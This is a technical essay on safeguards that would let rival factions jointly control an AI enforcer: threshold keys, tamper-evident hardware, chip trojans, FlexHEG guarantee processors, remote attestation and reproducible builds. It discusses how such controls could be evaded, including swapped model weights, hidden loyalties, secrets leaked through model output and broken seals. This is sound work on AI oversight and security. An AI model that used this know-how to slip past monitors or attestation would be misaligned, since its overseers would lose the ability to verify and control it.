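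Requiring all three shares makes a key harder to steal. If a spy has an independent 5 per cent chance of stealing each share, he has a 0.7 per cent chance of getting a 2-of-3 key and about a 0.01 per cent chance of getting a 3-of-3 key. The bigger problem with 2-of-3 is that two factions can combine their own shares to rewrite the agreement at the third's expense.

If every key holder must take part, one lost key can block the whole system. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the world's main association of cryptographers, ran its annual election with encrypted ballots and three trustees, all of whom had to help decrypt the result (IACR, 2025). One trustee irretrievably lost his key, so the association had to void the election and run it again. It has since decided on a 2-of-3 scheme, in which any two trustees can decrypt the result, and a written procedure for trustees.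 The IACR could repeat a vote within a month, but three armed factions that lost the key to their charter would have to reopen the negotiations. A faction that disliked the bargain might also "lose" its share on purpose, and nobody could prove that it had.

Adding shareholders allows a high threshold without a large risk that too many shares will be lost. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, manages the key at the top of DNSSEC, a system of signatures that lets computers check that an internet address is genuine. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains that ICANN keeps the key in devices that never connect to a network and can destroy the key if someone tampers with them. According to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*, using the key requires the credentials of three of seven Crypto Officers, and recovering certain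 backup material requires five of seven Recovery Key Share Holders. If each share has a 5 per cent chance of being lost in a year, the chance that fewer than five of the seven survive the year is only 0.4 per cent.

ICANN does this in public, with outsiders as witnesses. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* (2025) records a ceremony that ICANN broadcast live from El Segundo, California, on 12 February 2025. The agenda was to sign the working key for the next quarter and replace two officers. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists, among others, a recovery holder from Trinidad and Tobago who has served since 2010, and backups from Morocco, the Palestinian territories and Taiwan.

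Rival factions can't copy the ICANN scheme directly, because seven holders from three factions still represent only three interests. If faction A had three of the seven shares and B had two, they could reach a quorum of five without C. Simmons describes a "compartmented" scheme that prevents this. His example is a treaty that requires two members of a Russian team and two of an American team to agree, so extra Russian approvals can't replace American ones.

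Each faction could likewise split its own share among three officers, any two of whom can use it. The chance that a faction loses its share then falls from 5 to 0.7 per cent, and the chance of losing a 3-of-3 key falls from 14.3 to 2.2 per cent. If each faction instead has five officers, any three of whom can use its share, the chance of losing the key falls to about 0.35 per cent. A spy would have to corrupt at least two officers in every faction.

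Simmons's *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* gives the example of twelve officers at a missile battery whose shares reveal nothing, even when pooled, until a superior commander sends one more piece. Any two officers can then launch. The factions could split the charter key into recovery shares the same way and give the missing piece to their tribunal. If C's share were destroyed, A and B could rebuild the key, but only with the tribunal's help. C would have to weigh the risk of losing the key against the risk that a captured tribunal would help A and B rebuild it without C's consent.

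The right threshold also depends on what happens if nobody signs. A high threshold does little harm when inaction is safe, but the threshold should be low when inaction is dangerous.

A faction that finds signs of tampering can't wait for the consent of whoever did it, so one key share should be enough to pause the enforcer. A faction could abuse this to hold up payments, but if each pause lasts at most 72 hours and each faction gets four a year, the three factions together could pause it for at most 36 days a year. A longer pause should require shares from two factions.

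Ordinary rulings need a signing threshold that machines can meet more than once a second. Each faction's machine would hold a key share and sign if its copy of the enforcer reached the same ruling. If each machine is out of service 1 per cent of the time, a 3-of-3 rule would halt payments for about eleven days a year, and a 2-of-3 rule for less than three hours. But a 2-of-3 rule would let A and B spend C's money without C's consent. The bank can limit this risk by dividing oil revenue 40/30/30 as it arrives and requiring C's signature for any payment out of C's account.

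Amendments should need approval from all three factions, because the old charter stays in force while they argue. This rule should cover changes to the model, its instructions, the bank's dividing program and the thresholds themselves. However, A could then refuse to approve an urgent security fix until the others gave it something in return. If the factions copied ICANN's practice of authorising a working key for one quarter at a time, A could also threaten every quarter to let the enforcer lapse, so renewing an unchanged version should need approval from only two factions.

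Releasing the weights in readable form is the only act that a later vote cannot undo. It should require approval from several officers in each of the three factions, followed by a waiting period in which any faction can withdraw its approval.

| Action | Threshold | Chance a year of losing the key | What A and B could do to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause for up to 72 hours | 1 of 3 | 0.01% | Stop the enforcer for up to 24 days a year |
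| Ordinary rulings; renewing an unchanged version | 2 of 3 | 0.7% | Sign false rulings, but not spend C's money |
| Amending the charter, model, instructions or thresholds | 3 of 3 | 14.3%; 2.2% if any two of three officers can use each share | Nothing without C, unless they also control the tribunal's recovery piece |
| Releasing the weights | 3 of 3, several officers each, 30-day wait | As for amendments | Nothing through the key, though they might steal the weights from a running machine |

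### What the signers see

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Its main wallet required at least three signatures, and the thieves got them from Bybit's staff. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) reconstruct the attack in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The attackers, a North Korean state group, broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose web page Bybit used to manage the wallet. They altered the page so that it worked normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. When a signer approved what looked like a routine transfer, the page swapped in another instruction, collected the signature, and put the original details back for the next signer to see.

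The signers had a chance to notice because each had a separate signing device that received the real instruction. But the instruction was mostly a long string of code, and one of the few visible differences was a field called "operation" that had changed from 0 to 1. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the signers approved it without verifying the full details on their devices.

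Bybit used several keys, but its signers in effect all relied on one display. If each of three signers used separate software with a 1 per cent chance of being compromised, an attacker would fool all three one time in a million, compared with one time in a hundred if they shared software. Each faction should therefore write its own program to decode requests and show them on a display it built or bought itself. The display should put the request in words, such as "pay B 30 million from the oil account", and the device should reject anything it can't translate. Rivas and colleagues similarly argue that a simpler wallet, built for Bybit's few kinds of transfer, could have shown readable messages. They add that an independent service checking each transaction against fixed policies might have stopped the theft.

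Bybit's wallet also let the same threshold of three signatures approve a transfer or replace the program that ran the wallet. The attackers used the stolen approval to replace the program. The attack would have failed if payments and program changes had required separate keys.

A readable display helps less with a new model, because the device can show only a 64-character hash. The officer can only compare it with the hash his own engineers calculated.

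### Splitting the weights

The simplest way to protect the weights is to encrypt them and split only the key. In a secret-sharing scheme, each share is as large as the secret, so splitting a one-terabyte model would leave every faction with a terabyte to guard, while a share of the encryption key is 32 bytes. Any faction can then store the encrypted file.

Splitting the key protects the weights only until the enforcer runs. An ordinary machine needs the readable weights in its memory, so the factions have to release the key to it at every restart. Any two factions that can do this could also combine their shares on another computer and read the weights there. Only the devices that hold the shares can prevent this, by releasing them solely to an approved machine, and C must trust those devices to resist tampering by A and B. Without such devices, the factions could not make restarting the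 enforcer easier than releasing its weights.

In principle the factions could run the model without ever assembling the weights. Each weight is split into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, one for each faction. On the eleven-hour clock, a weight of 7 might become 2 for A, 9 for B and 7 for C. To multiply the weight by an input of 5, each faction multiplies its own number by 5. The results, 10, 45 and 35, add up to 90, which counts as 2, as does the true product, 35. Multiplying by a known input takes no communication. After the first layer, however, the intermediate results must also stay secret, since they would reveal the weights. Multiplying two secret numbers produces terms such as A's part of one times B's part of the other. No faction can calculate these terms alone, so the machines have to exchange masked messages. The steps between the multiplications, such as comparing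 two numbers, take even more messages.

This method is very slow. In 2023, three servers running a system called PUMA reportedly took about five minutes to produce one word fragment with LLaMA-7B, a small model by today's standards, with seven billion weights. An ordinary computer with a good graphics chip produces dozens a second. At PUMA's speed, a ruling with 1,000 fragments of reasoning would have taken about three and a half days, and even a system a hundred times faster would need 50 minutes. PUMA's design also assumes that no two servers collude, so it would protect C's interest in the weights only as well as a 2-of-3 key does. The method is more practical for small jobs, such as adding up revenue from private accounts.

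### Keys that have to last for decades

A charter might have to hold for fifty years, and its cryptography might not last that long. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the algorithms or publish the methods, and they described no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies have moved up their switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

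Shamir's scheme is safe from any such discovery, because too few shares give a group no information about the secret. FROST lacks this protection. Connolly and colleagues state that it depends on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem and isn't designed to be post-quantum. Nobody outside a small circle knows whether the new weaknesses affect that problem, but a faction signing a fifty-year charter shouldn't rely on it staying hard. Even ICANN, which plans its changes years ahead, would need to reconsider its plans. *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (February 2026) would move ICANN's root key from RSA to ECDSA, neither of which is post-quantum.

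The factions can keep signatures secure by installing new keys before anyone learns to forge signatures made with the old ones, but new keys can't protect a secret that has already been sent. If A recorded the encrypted message carrying B's share in 2026 and the encryption fails in 2035, A gets the share. Refreshing the shares protects the signing key, because an old share can't be combined with new ones. It doesn't protect the weights, because anyone who copied the encrypted file can decrypt it if they later obtain the old key, so couriers should carry the shares of that key by hand.

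The newer methods may not last either. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use. The charter's amendment key should therefore combine two signatures based on different mathematics, such as the standard schemes ML-DSA, which relies on lattice problems, and SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions. All three factions could also approve a standby method at the start, so that any two can switch to it in an emergency.

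A faction might announce that a cryptographic method is broken just to force a renegotiation, and the others would have to judge the claim. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, a full attack such as the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and check whether it recovers keys. A modestly faster attack, such as the one on AES, is much harder to confirm, and even a computer-checked proof needs experts to check that it proves the right statement. The charter could therefore have the factions switch methods when someone produces a working forgery against a test key.

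Threshold versions of the post-quantum standards exist, but they are new. ML-DSA is hard to split because the signer makes several attempts and discards any that would leak information about the key. Several holders must do this together without showing one another the discarded attempts. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (Celi, del Pino and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme for small groups whose signatures pass the standard check. *Quorus* (2026) works for any number of parties and needs as little as 150 kilobytes of messages per party for each attempt. At about four attempts per signature, signing 100,000 rulings a day would take about 60 gigabytes of messages per faction, which an ordinary office connection can carry. At a workshop of NIST, the US standards agency, Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues (2026) presented a design for up to 64 signers that also generates the key jointly.

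*Quorus* and the design by Bienstock and colleagues both assume that most participants are honest, which allows for at most one cheat among three factions. That is enough for ordinary rulings, which two dishonest factions could sign anyway, but not for amendments, where C needs protection from A and B together. Other designs tolerate cheating by all but one participant, usually with more rounds of messages. None of these designs has official approval yet. NIST has published the final version of its call for threshold schemes, according to the programme of ICMC, a conference on cryptographic hardware and software, but the formal submissions were still to come.

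With three factions, it is easier for each to sign with its own ordinary ML-DSA key and for the bank to count the signatures. Three signatures take up about 10 kilobytes, so a day's 100,000 rulings take up about one gigabyte. This method uses only the published standard and shows who signed. Threshold cryptography then matters mainly for decrypting the weights, where there is a single key to protect.

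## Hardware that reveals tampering

Splitting the decryption key protects the weights only if the machine that receives them does what the factions think it does. Suppose the enforcer is in the capital, where A's guards control the doors and A's electricians may be alone with the equipment. C wants to know if anyone has opened the machine, and in some cases wants it to stop working if they have.

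A tamper-evident device shows afterwards that someone got in, like the foil under the cap of a medicine bottle. A tamper-resistant device makes getting in slow and expensive, as a safe does. A tamper-responding device detects an attack in progress and acts on it, usually by erasing its secret keys.

The choice between hardware that leaves evidence of tampering and hardware that responds to it depends on whether the factions could undo the harm. If A tampers with the machine and overpays itself, B and C can deduct the money from A's next share, so evidence is enough if they find it soon. If A copies the weights, no deduction will help, and C needs a device that erases the key before A can copy them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) adds that evidence deters only a cheat who wants to stay hidden. Stopping a cheat who doesn't mind being discovered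 requires a device that responds to tampering.

### Seals, cameras and boxes that erase their keys

The cheapest protection is a seal with a random pattern. The factions brush clear varnish full of glitter over the screws and seams, and each photographs the result from several angles. A forger would have to reproduce the position and tilt of hundreds of flakes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests using glitter and photographs to identify individual chips when inspections are rare. Each faction must keep its own photographs, because someone who can swap the photographs doesn't need to copy the seal. Attackers have reportedly defeated some seals from the Cold War.

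A seal also can't alert C to a break-in until somebody inspects it. With monthly inspections, a break-in would go unnoticed for about 15 days on average, during which the enforcer would make 1.5 million rulings. Cameras shorten the delay if C can tell that the pictures are live, and infrared cameras, microphones and vibration sensors can back them up. But sensors can also reveal secrets. Someone who measures a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can work out some of the data it is processing, so A should agree only to much coarser readings.

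Keys need more protection than a seal provides. A hardware security module is a small sealed computer that stores secret keys and uses them without releasing them. Banks rely on them, and so does ICANN for the internet's root key. The American standard FIPS 140-3 defines four security levels for these modules. Level 1 requires only ordinary production-quality parts. At level 2, tampering must leave visible evidence. A level 3 module must erase its secrets when someone opens a cover or door, and a level 4 module must detect penetration from any direction and withstand manipulation of its voltage and temperature. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at level 4, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although an older IBM model had been broken. The certificate covers a design, so C can't use it to check whether a courier swapped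 the unit on its desk.

The usual way to detect a drill is to wrap the device in a mesh of fine, winding wire and keep measuring the wire's resistance or capacitance. Cutting or displacing the wire changes the reading, which triggers the device to erase its keys. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. Alternatively, the device can calculate its key from the mesh's electrical quirks, which differ from one mesh to the next. This is called a physically unclonable function, and it needs no battery because damaging the mesh destroys the key. But calculating the key can take seconds, while an active sensor can react in milliseconds, so Petrie and Aarne suggest using both.

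Erasing keys may not be enough for an AI chip that anyone could put to other uses, so designers have considered capacitors that burn out the chip when someone breaks in. The enforcer doesn't need this, because a machine that has lost its signing share can't pay anybody.

A technician could disable a device that erases its keys at the first sign of tampering just by shaking it. The other factions can replace a lost share of the signing key but not of the amendment key, so officers who each hold part of an amendment share should keep their devices in different buildings.

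Existing security modules are small and run cool, but a single AI chip can give off 1,200 watts, about as much as an electric heater, and all of that heat must escape through the protective wall. Air could pass through a metal foam that blocks any straight path for a probe, or a closed loop of liquid could carry the heat to the wall. Even then, Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) made the same point about attackers with unlimited time, who can read secrets off a chip while it runs.

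*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of security blocks across a chip, so that bypassing them would take thousands of precise edits. The aim is to stop a state from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. An enforcer might run on only a few dozen chips, and a faction that stood to gain control of a country could afford to spend millions on each, so a defense that makes mass tampering too expensive may not protect it.

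### Flaws planted before delivery

These methods all show whether anyone has changed the machine since the factions sealed it. C also needs to know whether the machine was trustworthy when they sealed it.

A company protecting its own model can mostly rely on people it chooses. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded racks, controlled buildings and AI chips that run only authorized code and stay secure under physical attack. The company picks the supplier, hires the guards and decides who authorizes the code. Rival factions have nobody they all trust to do these jobs. If faction A buys the chips, B and C fear that A had them altered during design, manufacture or delivery. If B supplies a monitoring device for A's building, A fears that it will be used to spy. The device must report accurately to C without leaking A's secrets. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) lists both concerns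 among its security requirements for AI hardware, which must be trustworthy and contain no hidden surveillance channel.

These fears have precedent. Cryptographers suspect that the US National Security Agency planted a weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a published standard for generating random numbers. Anyone who can predict the random numbers B's device uses when it signs can calculate B's share of the key.

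A planted flaw can also be almost invisible. In 2013 Georg Becker, Francesco Regazzoni, Christof Paar and Wayne Burleson studied changes to a chip's doping, the trace elements that determine how each part of the silicon conducts. They altered the design of a random number generator so its output became easier to predict but still passed the standard tests. The wires and transistor outlines stayed the same, so an inspector comparing microscope photographs with the plans would have seen nothing wrong. Another team later showed that an electron microscope can reveal such changes, but only after the inspector strips away the upper layers and ruins the chip.

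Advanced AI chips are even harder to inspect, with tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, nobody knows how to image such a chip without destroying it, or how to prove that two chips are identical. So a laboratory could take apart dozens of chips, find no tampering, and still not know whether the next one is safe. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys ways of using AI to look for flaws in chip designs. These methods help against a dishonest designer, but they don't show whether the factory built the design that the AI checked.

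### Random selection, simple chips and rival suppliers

The factions can still make a planted flaw unlikely to reach the enforcer. If the machine needs ten chips, they can buy 1,000 and randomly draw ten for the machine and another 100 for laboratories to take apart. A supplier who altered one chip would have a 1 per cent chance of getting it into the machine. Altering more chips raises that chance but makes discovery more likely. The supplier does best by altering nine, which gives a 3.7 per cent chance of getting one into the machine without the laboratories finding another. Taking apart 300 chips instead of 100 lowers the supplier's best chance to 1.4 per cent.

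These figures hold only if the laboratories recognize every altered chip they open, which is plausible for a simple chip but doubtful for an advanced one. Destroying 100 simple controllers costs a few hundred dollars, while destroying 100 AI chips at $30,000 each costs $3 million.

International proposals test a much smaller share of devices. The companion report *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests testing one finished device in 1,000. That would catch a batch of 1,000 altered devices 63 per cent of the time, but a batch of ten only 1 per cent of the time. This rate suits a treaty whose parties worry about thousands of altered chips. The Oxford group considers inspection of finished chips inadequate where a single altered chip could compromise the whole system, and an enforcer is such a system.

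Older, simpler chips reduce the problem because laboratories can image them reliably. They are too slow to run a modern model, but they can hold keys, check signatures and compare results. The factions could therefore put a simple chip they all trust at the entrance to a sealed box and run the model on fast, untrusted chips inside. Another option is a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. The factory can't know which part of it will handle the signing key, and its regular structure may be easier to inspect.

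The factions can also have A's supplier and B's supplier each build a chip to the same specification, with the enforcer acting only when the two chips agree. A flaw in one chip can then stop the enforcer but can't make it pay the wrong person. Adding a third chip and acting when any two agree would prevent such stoppages, but it would let two suppliers collude, as a 2-of-3 key would. Comparing answers also doesn't stop a chip from leaking secrets by radio. For that reason, and to protect the part that compares the answers, Aarne and Petrie suggest nested enclosures, each built by a different bloc. They think such duplication might raise the cost of protection from 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's cost.

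The remaining method is joint assembly under observation. In the scheme that Aarne and Petrie describe, cameras and a resident observer from each bloc watch the production line, and the machines are locked to one approved design. The chips then go in sealed packaging to randomly chosen test centres, where someone other than the manufacturer tests them. This works for a small, openly published chip. According to the Oxford report, observing production of the most advanced chips would probably meet fierce resistance, because it would expose trade secrets of firms such as TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and Nvidia, which designs most of those chips.

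Testing also needs joint observation. If C examines the device alone, A has to worry that C tampered with it, and if A then examines it alone, C has the same worry. The Oxford group therefore proposes a hardware verification facility where engineers from all sides work on the device in the same room.

### What happened with nuclear warheads

Arms-control scientists have worked on the same problem since the 1990s. An inspector can confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would also reveal how the warhead is built. An information barrier is a computer between the detector and the inspector that compares the measurement with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and lights a green or red lamp.

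The country that owns the warhead worries that the barrier will reveal secrets, while the inspector worries that it will show a pass whatever it measures. The owner also can't let the inspector take the equipment home after it has measured a warhead. One remedy is to build several identical copies and let the inspector randomly choose one to measure the warhead and another to take home and dismantle.

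The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. At Los Alamos in 2000, American scientists showed a Russian delegation a system that checked six properties of a plutonium weapon component and showed the results only through lamps. Russian scientists demonstrated their own system in 2009. Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began designing an information barrier together in 2007. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton built a prototype around the 6502, a 1975 processor with about 3,500 transistors. They reasoned that nobody making chips for home computers in the 1970s would have hidden a flaw in them to fool warhead inspectors decades later.

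None of these systems has ever checked a warhead under a treaty, and the engineering was only part of the difficulty. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than technical calculations. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

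The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went better. It relied on equipment at a Soviet factory that let American inspectors check departing missiles without learning too much about them. Work on that equipment had begun years before the two countries signed the treaty. Rival factions would do well to start building their devices before they finish the charter.

A warhead inspector needs only one answer, which a lamp can show while revealing little else. The AI enforcer issues about 100,000 rulings a day, some with pages of reasoning, and an altered machine could hide secrets in the wording. To reduce this risk, the factions could immediately release only "pay" or "refuse" and keep the reasoning under joint lock, although this would slow appeals.

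### FlexHEG

The proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, applies these ideas to AI chips. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set out an early version, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the 2025 reports by Petrie and Aarne. Each AI chip, or group of chips, gets a small second chip called a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure around both. In the most thorough design, all data and instructions must pass through the guarantee processor, which checks them against an agreed rule and can block work that breaks it. It can also sign a statement that the owner followed the rule, without revealing what the owner was computing. IFP, an American think tank, argues that software alone can't yet do this, because mathematical proofs about AI computations still take far too much computing power.

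The AI chip's design can stay secret, because outsiders need to trust only the enclosure and the guarantee processor, whose design would be public. Encryption would protect data moving between enclosures. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the data a 2022 Nvidia H100 chip exchanges with neighbouring chips would take about 3 per cent of its computing power. The rules could change only with signatures from an agreed number of parties, as with the charter.

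The factions could run the enforcer on hardware that reveals tampering and also install that hardware in their own computers. Aarne and Petrie call agreements about each side's own computers balance-of-power guarantees, because they aim to stop any side from getting too far ahead in AI. The simplest is a cap on the computation used to train a model. Better methods would gradually get more out of the same computation, so this cap would only slow a leader down. A cap on what the finished model can do would be tighter, but it needs tests that a determined developer can't fool. The parties could also agree to share their leading models on hardware that would let the recipient use a model privately but not copy it or remove its safeguards.

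Or each side could hold a veto. Every chip would need a regularly renewed licence, and the other sides could refuse to renew it. Aarne and Petrie don't expect anyone to use the veto often. They see it as leverage that a side falling behind could use to demand that the leader slow down or share. In the civil-war example, if a licence lasts 30 days, a faction that walks out of the settlement can keep using its chips for at most 30 days. The danger is that B and C could shut down A's hospitals in a dispute about oil. To prevent that, the chips could allow a basic level of use, perhaps at reduced speed, that no vote could take away. But then nobody could repair a security flaw in the basic level without the owner's cooperation.

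Aarne and Petrie also discuss sovereignty guarantees, under which a state could keep its lead but would prove that its AI systems can't threaten others, for example because its drones refuse to attack. They call this one of their most speculative ideas.

The 2025 reports set 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. They estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods would take two to ten person-years, and designing an open guarantee processor ten to forty. The prototype they mention tests the measuring part by monitoring a chip's power use at high resolution, but rivals would have to rely on the enclosure and the trustworthy processor.

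### How much to enclose

The Oxford group considers enclosures ranging from a single chip to an entire data centre. Larger ones are quicker to build because engineers don't have to modify the chips, but they have more surface to protect and more parts that can break. Each repair requires opening the seal while every side watches.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate how long several of these options would take to design and put in place. They rate feasibility "high" when they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" when the work needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. They call a chip "tamper-proof" if it destroys itself when someone breaks in.

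| What the factions enclose | Main advantage | Main drawback | Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | An attacker needs rare tools to reach the circuits | Often needs new chips and the maker's help | Tamper-evident: high, 1–5 years. Tamper-proof: medium, 1–5 years |
| A pod of dozens to hundreds of chips | Can hold a whole large model | Opening the seal for one repair exposes every chip | FlexHEG on chips or servers: medium, 2–5 years |
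| A shipping container | The owner can keep its location secret | Repairs mean a trip back to the joint facility | None |
| A data centre | Can use ordinary cameras, guards and locks | Many people, cables and doors to watch | Mutually trusted data centre: medium, 1–6 years |

The estimates date from November 2024 and assume governments as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of the estimates. The years count from when governments start making that kind of effort, so the passage of two years since November 2024 hasn't by itself brought the hardware any closer.

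Most of these estimates consist mainly of research and development time. Options that need new AI chips take longer, because the new chips must first make up a significant share of all computing power. Three factions that want one enforcer can avoid waiting for new chips to spread by putting a single pod in a jointly guarded room. They would buy ordinary AI chips at random, seal them in behind two simple gatekeeper chips from rival suppliers, and include spares so that nobody has to open the pod to replace failed chips. If the model needs 72 chips, the factions seal in 80, and each chip has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year, the chance that more than eight fail in the first year is 1.8 per cent.

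C would still have to trust that the 80 fast chips contain nothing that can send a signal past the wall, and that no one with a state's budget can open the wall unnoticed. C can reduce both risks by placing its own guards and sensors around the room, but no one can yet rule out either by examining the hardware.

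## Proving which weights and code are running

A machine with unbroken seals can still run the wrong program. If A's technicians handled the last restart, they may have loaded a retrained copy of the model without breaking the seals. Remote attestation lets B and C check for this from a distance. A chip inside the machine signs a statement of the code and data the machine has loaded, and each faction verifies that statement on its own computer. The devices that hold the factions' shares of the decryption key also check the statement before releasing the shares.

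### From power-on to a signed report

A computer starts in stages, each loading the next. In a measured boot, the hardware hashes each piece before it runs. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD's server processors do this. A small security processor, separate from the main cores, keeps a running value. For each new piece, it replaces that value with a hash of the old value, the piece's own hash and the piece's position in memory. The final value, called the launch measurement, therefore depends on every byte loaded and on the order of the pieces.

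A toy hash function starts at 0 and, for each piece of data, doubles the running value, adds the piece, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 11. The pieces 4, 7 and 2 give 4, then 15, which becomes 4, then 10. If someone loads the 7 before the 4, the final value is 5. A cheater could easily find other pieces that also end at 10, but nobody knows how to do this with a real hash function.

The launch measurement covers the firmware, the core of the operating system, a small set of start-up files, the start-up settings and the processor's initial state. It leaves out everything the machine loads later, including the weights, which might fill a terabyte. The enforcer program therefore has to hash the weights itself. C can rely on that hash because the program is one of the start-up files, so the launch measurement identifies the program that computed it.

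Hashing a terabyte at two gigabytes a second takes about eight minutes, and A could swap the file on the disk after the hash finishes. A hash tree prevents this by letting the operating system check each block every time it reads it. To build the tree, the factions divide the file into blocks of 4,096 bytes, hash each block, pack the hashes into new blocks, and repeat until one hash remains. For a one-terabyte file, checking a block takes five hashes.

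C starts the check by sending a fresh random number. The enforcer program creates a new pair of keys and writes a manifest, which lists the hashes of the weights, the standing instructions and the charter. It hashes the random number, the new public key and the manifest together and passes the result to the security processor, which puts it next to the launch measurement in a report of about one kilobyte and signs the report. The random number prevents A from reusing an old report. C encrypts its key share with the public key so that only the machine named in the report can read it, which stops A from letting the real enforcer answer C while another machine collects the key shares.

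C also has to know that the signature came from a real chip. AMD builds secret values into each processor at the factory, and the processor derives its signing key from those values and its firmware version. AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key and signs it with an intermediate key, which AMD's root key has signed. C follows this chain from the root to the chip and checks that AMD hasn't revoked the certificate. Asad and his co-authors advise keeping a copy of the root's public key on the checking computer, because anyone who controlled the network could otherwise supply a false one.

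A valid signature shows only that the report came from a genuine AMD chip, on which A could run anything. So the last step is to compare the report's contents with what the factions agreed. C checks the launch measurement, the random number and the manifest. It also checks that the firmware is recent enough and that the chip's debugging mode, which would let A look inside, is off. B does the same with its own random number and software.

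| What the machine loads | Where its hash or version appears | How C knows the right value |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, operating system, enforcer program | Launch measurement | C builds them from source code it has read |
| Weights | Manifest | All three factions signed the hash of the agreed file |
| Standing instructions and charter | Manifest | C reads the text and hashes it |
| The processor's own firmware | Version number in the report | C relies on the chip maker |
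| AI chips and their firmware | A separate report from each chip, which the enforcer program checks | C relies on the chip maker |

With this procedure alone, C learns of a wrong program only after it has started. AMD's chips offer a stricter option, in which the owners sign the expected launch measurement in advance and the security processor will not start anything else. The factions could sign the measurement with the key they use for amendments. A might leave out the signed measurement, but the report would then not refer to the amendment key, and the other factions' devices would withhold their shares.

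### Confidential computing on processors and AI chips

Attestation is one part of confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts a program's memory so that the machine's owner cannot read it or secretly change it. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX both protect a virtual machine, a complete simulated computer running inside a real one. Attestation cannot prevent the owner from switching off the real machine, so A could still stop payments by cutting the power.

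Large models run on AI chips rather than ordinary processors, and these chips now have similar protection. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk dates Nvidia's first confidential AI chip, the H100, to 2023. The processor's protected program requests a signed report from each AI chip before sending it any weights, so an enforcer on 72 chips would need 72 reports. According to *πCreds* (2026), a paper on credentials that AI models issue from inside protected hardware, the slowdown from this protection comes mostly from moving data between the processor and the AI chip, so many language-model jobs lose little speed. An enforcer should also lose little speed, since it loads its weights once and then exchanges only short texts.

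### Turning a hash into knowledge

A matching hash is useful only if C knows what was hashed. For the weights, that is a file the factions trained or tested together, though it may still contain a hidden loyalty. Code is different because people write and read source code, but the chip runs machine code that a program called a compiler produces from it. C could read every line of the source and still not know whether A compiled something else.

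The factions need a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets a byte-for-byte identical file. Many ordinary programs don't meet this requirement. According to Asad and colleagues, the measurement would change if the file contained a timestamp, if a component's version weren't fixed, or if the compiler's output varied from run to run. The factions would therefore agree on the version of every tool and a date to set the clock to. Each would then build the system in its own laboratory and calculate the launch measurement it expects.

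Somebody also has to read the source code. Linux, the usual operating system for such machines, has more than 40 million lines, mostly for hardware that the enforcer would not have. An engineer who reads 200 lines an hour would need about 100 working years to read all of it, but only 250 hours to read a purpose-built system of 50,000 lines. Each faction can use its own AI to look for flaws, but this helps only if that AI is free of the other factions' influence.

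Reading source code carefully is not enough to rule out a hidden flaw, as Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in a 1984 lecture. Suppose an early version of a compiler contains two tricks. When it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both tricks again. Its author can then delete the tricks from the source code, and every later version will still contain them. If the factions all used such a compiler, it could make the bank's signature checker accept a key known only to A, and all three builds would still match because they would contain the same flaw.

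David A. Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, checks the suspect compiler, K, using a second compiler, L, which might be slow and crude. C first uses L to compile K's source code. The result differs from K's program file because L translates differently, but it should behave as the source prescribes. C then uses this program to compile K's source again. The second result should match, byte for byte, the file that K produces when it compiles its own source. If K contained Thompson's tricks, the two files would differ because only K's file would include them.

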